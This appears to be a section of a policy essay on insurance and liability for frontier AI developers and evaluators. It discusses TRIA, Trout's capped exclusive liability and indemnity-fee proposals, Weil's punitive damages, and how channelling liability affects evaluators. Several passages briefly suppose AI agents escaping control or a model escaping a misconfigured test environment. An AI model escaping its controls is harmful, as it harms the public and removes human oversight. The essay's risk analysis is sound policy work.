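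Under the terms in force since 2020, the Treasury pays only if it has certified the attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest and the insurer 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million.

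The government charges insurers nothing in advance, but it can later recover some or all of what it pays out through surcharges on commercial policies. The programme has never paid a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026). It expires in December 2027. By late September 2026, both chambers of Congress had passed seven-year extensions, but their bills differed on key thresholds, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026).

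The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) would do little for an AI evaluator, even if a terrorist used a model that the evaluator had wrongly cleared, because Congress removed professional liability insurance from the programme in 2005. TRIA also doesn't cover accidents, such as a model escaping from a test. To help evaluators buy insurance, a similar backstop for AI would need to cover both professional liability and accidents.

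### Trout's plan for developer liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislator might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat, or whether they affect critical infrastructure. Trout wrote the paper before he joined the AI insurer AIUC.

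The developer's liability for these events would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that it was careless. The developer could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their losses. Its liability would also be exclusive, meaning that victims could not sue anyone else. A cap would limit the developer's total liability, which it would have to insure.

Trout gives several reasons for making the insurance compulsory. Developers may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe, and those that most underestimate the danger may grow fastest. A premium turns an uncertain future loss into a definite cost today that even an optimistic developer can't ignore. If every developer has to buy cover, insurers needn't worry that only the most dangerous will apply.

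Capped and exclusive liability would make the risk easier to insure. Without exclusive liability, one accident could lead to claims on the policies of the developer, the evaluator and several suppliers. Insurers would have to hold money for each policy, so they could sell less cover to the developer.

### A government programme priced by risk

Trout's other proposal, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), is a government indemnity programme for losses that no private insurer could bear. Developers that train models above a certain level of effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms) would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk.

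A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in regular surveys how likely those disasters were. If a model had a 0.05% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the fee for that risk might be $50 million. If better safeguards reduced the experts' estimate to 0.02%, the fee would fall to $20 million. Nuclear operators used to pay the government indemnity fees based on a reactor's maximum power, so operating the reactor more safely did not lower their fees.

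The developers would have an obvious reason to report low risks. Trout would therefore make independent experts the large majority of respondents, and might ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. He would also use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method invented by Drazen Prelec, which asks respondents for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns points for being more common than people predicted:

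score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If respondents expect 10% of the group to put the risk above 1%, and 25% actually do, that answer scores ln(2.5), or about 0.92. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so honest answers should score well on average. This works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest, and collusion could defeat it.

The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which favours projects with several backers. Under the basic formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project on detecting hidden abilities, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

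Trout acknowledges that both methods need more testing, and he wants the programme to have an expiry date. He also accepts that the government could not pay compensation for human extinction either, so in that case the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous activity.

The idea of a backstop has also reached the insurance industry. In the 2026 paper on an "AI insurance stack", public money would cover losses above what private insurers can pay.

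### Weil's case for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would use lawsuits over smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of uninsurable ones. In Trout's summary, courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when the harm is of a kind correlated with an uninsurable risk. Weil also favours requiring developers to carry liability insurance so they can pay such awards.

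Suppose, for example, that each year a developer's agents have a 1% chance of escaping control and causing $10 million of damage, and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe through the same kind of failure. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year, but the developer could never pay for the catastrophe itself. To make the developer bear that expected cost, a court would have to add $10 billion to the award in the smaller case, because that case has only a 1% chance of happening each year.

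This approach has the advantage that the developer would have to pay when warning signs such as small escapes occurred, which would give it a strong reason to prevent them. No agency would need to calculate a fee before every training run.

Trout doubts that courts could estimate the correlation reliably, or that developers would learn from such awards what to fix. Developers might spend the money on lawyers instead. He also warns that the awards may be unconstitutional. In the example, the punitive damages are 1,000 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Developers could not easily rely on insurance to pay the awards, because some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages for a customer's own wrongdoing. A legislature could change that rule, but few insurers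 could afford a $10 billion award.

### Do caps and guarantees subsidise danger?

A liability cap leaves somebody else to bear the losses above it. If a developer has a 0.1% annual chance of causing $100 billion of harm, a $16 billion cap spares it an expected cost of $84 million a year. This is a subsidy, even though the government pays the developer nothing, and it could lead the developer to take too little care or release more dangerous systems.

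Economists have argued over the size of this subsidy for nuclear power. Faure and Vanden Borre cite an estimate that it totaled $111 billion by 1988, which other economists thought was at least four times too high. The original Act provided $500 million from the government on top of $60 million from the operator. Congress began replacing the government money with payments from reactor owners in 1975, so the remaining subsidy depends mainly on how likely an accident is to exceed the cap.

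Supporters reply that victims might receive more money with the cap than without it. Trout points out that liability is already limited in practice because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $10 billion had to carry insurance up to a $16 billion cap, victims of the $100 billion disaster would receive $6 billion more than from an uninsured developer with unlimited liability.

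This argument works only if the cap is higher than what the developer could pay itself, as Trout recommends. That condition is now hard to meet for the richest developers. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in September 2026, together with the proceeds of its share offering, came to about $213 billion. A $16 billion cap would protect Anthropic at its victims' expense. Trout suggests that raising a cap far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful, but private insurers could cover only a tiny part of $200 billion. For such companies, a legislator would need to set a very high cap, with insurance covering the first losses and the developer's own assets covering the rest up to the cap.

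Trout also argues that the state already guarantees part of the risk without charging for it, because voters would expect relief after a disaster. A compulsory fee would reduce that hidden subsidy, provided the fee reflected the risk. TRIA's surcharges reflect risk poorly because they come after an attack and fall on policyholders in general.

### What these designs would do to an evaluator

In the earlier hospital example, an evaluator with a $5 million policy owed $36.5 million of its own money after a false clearance. If the law let the hospital group sue only the developer, the evaluator would owe the group nothing, and the group could collect its full $40 million from the developer and the developer's insurer.

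| Design | Can victims sue the evaluator? | Who pays them? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive developer liability | No | The developer and its insurer |
| Omnibus cover | Yes | Mainly the developer's insurer |
| Backstop like TRIA | Yes | The evaluator's insurer, with state help for large losses |
| Trout's indemnity programme with exclusive liability | No | The government |
| Weil's punitive damages | Yes, for ordinary damages | The developer, and the evaluator for its own negligence |

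The evaluator would still need a modest policy under all of these designs. Nuclear channelling concerns harm to the public, so a similar rule for AI would not stop a developer from suing the evaluator over a leaked secret or a false alarm. The rule could also exclude smaller accidents. If a legislator set the threshold for a Critical AI Occurrence at $1 billion, an evaluator could owe $40 million for a $40 million disaster but nothing for a $40 billion one. Unless the rule also covered smaller claims, the evaluator would remain exposed to the losses most likely to bankrupt it.

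Channelling would also weaken the evaluator's financial reason to be careful, but that reason is often weak already. The evaluator in the earlier example, with $2 million in assets, had too little to lose to spend $100,000 on extra testing, even with a $5 million policy, so it would skip the tests with or without channelling. A developer strictly liable for the whole loss should be willing to pay for the tests, because they would reduce its expected liability by $200,000.

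The case for channelling is much weaker when the evaluator controls the risk. Even a small evaluator would find it worthwhile to check its test environment for a route to the internet if it had to pay for an intrusion. If the developer's insurer paid instead, the evaluator would lose that incentive. The developer might not notice the fault, as happened in the tests that Irregular misconfigured. Exclusive liability could also make the developer of a public model pay for an accident during a test it never commissioned. The developer might respond by blocking independent testing.

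Under Trout's indemnity programme, the experts surveyed about a model's risk would presumably read its evaluation reports, so a reassuring report could save the developer millions of dollars in fees. An evaluator that depended on the developer for work would therefore have a conflict of interest in writing the report and in any part it took in the survey.

Channelling liability to the provider would be a poor fit for notified bodies unless providers also had to carry insurance, which the EU AI Act does not require. If French law had allowed women with PIP breast implants to sue only PIP, which was bankrupt, most of them would have had little chance of compensation, and TÜV Rheinland's compulsory insurance would have gone unused.

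### Keeping evaluators careful

A legislator could protect evaluators from victims' claims but let the developer's insurer recover money from an evaluator that was grossly negligent. An evaluator that worked carefully but missed a well-hidden ability would owe nothing, while one that cleared a model without reading the test results might have to repay the insurer up to a fixed amount, such as $5 million. That is only 1% of a $500 million claim, but it would matter to a small organisation and be low enough to insure. The insurer would be tempted to allege gross negligence after every large payment, so the evaluator would also need cover for its legal costs.

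A regulator can impose fines before anyone is hurt. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Department of Energy pays the public liability of the contractors that run its nuclear facilities but can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their staff can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. The law limits fines on nonprofit contractors to the management fees they earn under the contract. Under the same limit, a regulator could not fine METR, which accepts no fee for its evaluations.

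An evaluator could lose far more money from losing its registration than from a fine, because it might lose all the work that requires registration. But California's planned register will not cover every test of a frontier model, and Illinois has no register. A regulator might also hesitate to ban one of the few organisations able to test for biological or cyber abilities. Suspending an evaluator from one kind of test until it had fixed the problem would be a more credible threat.
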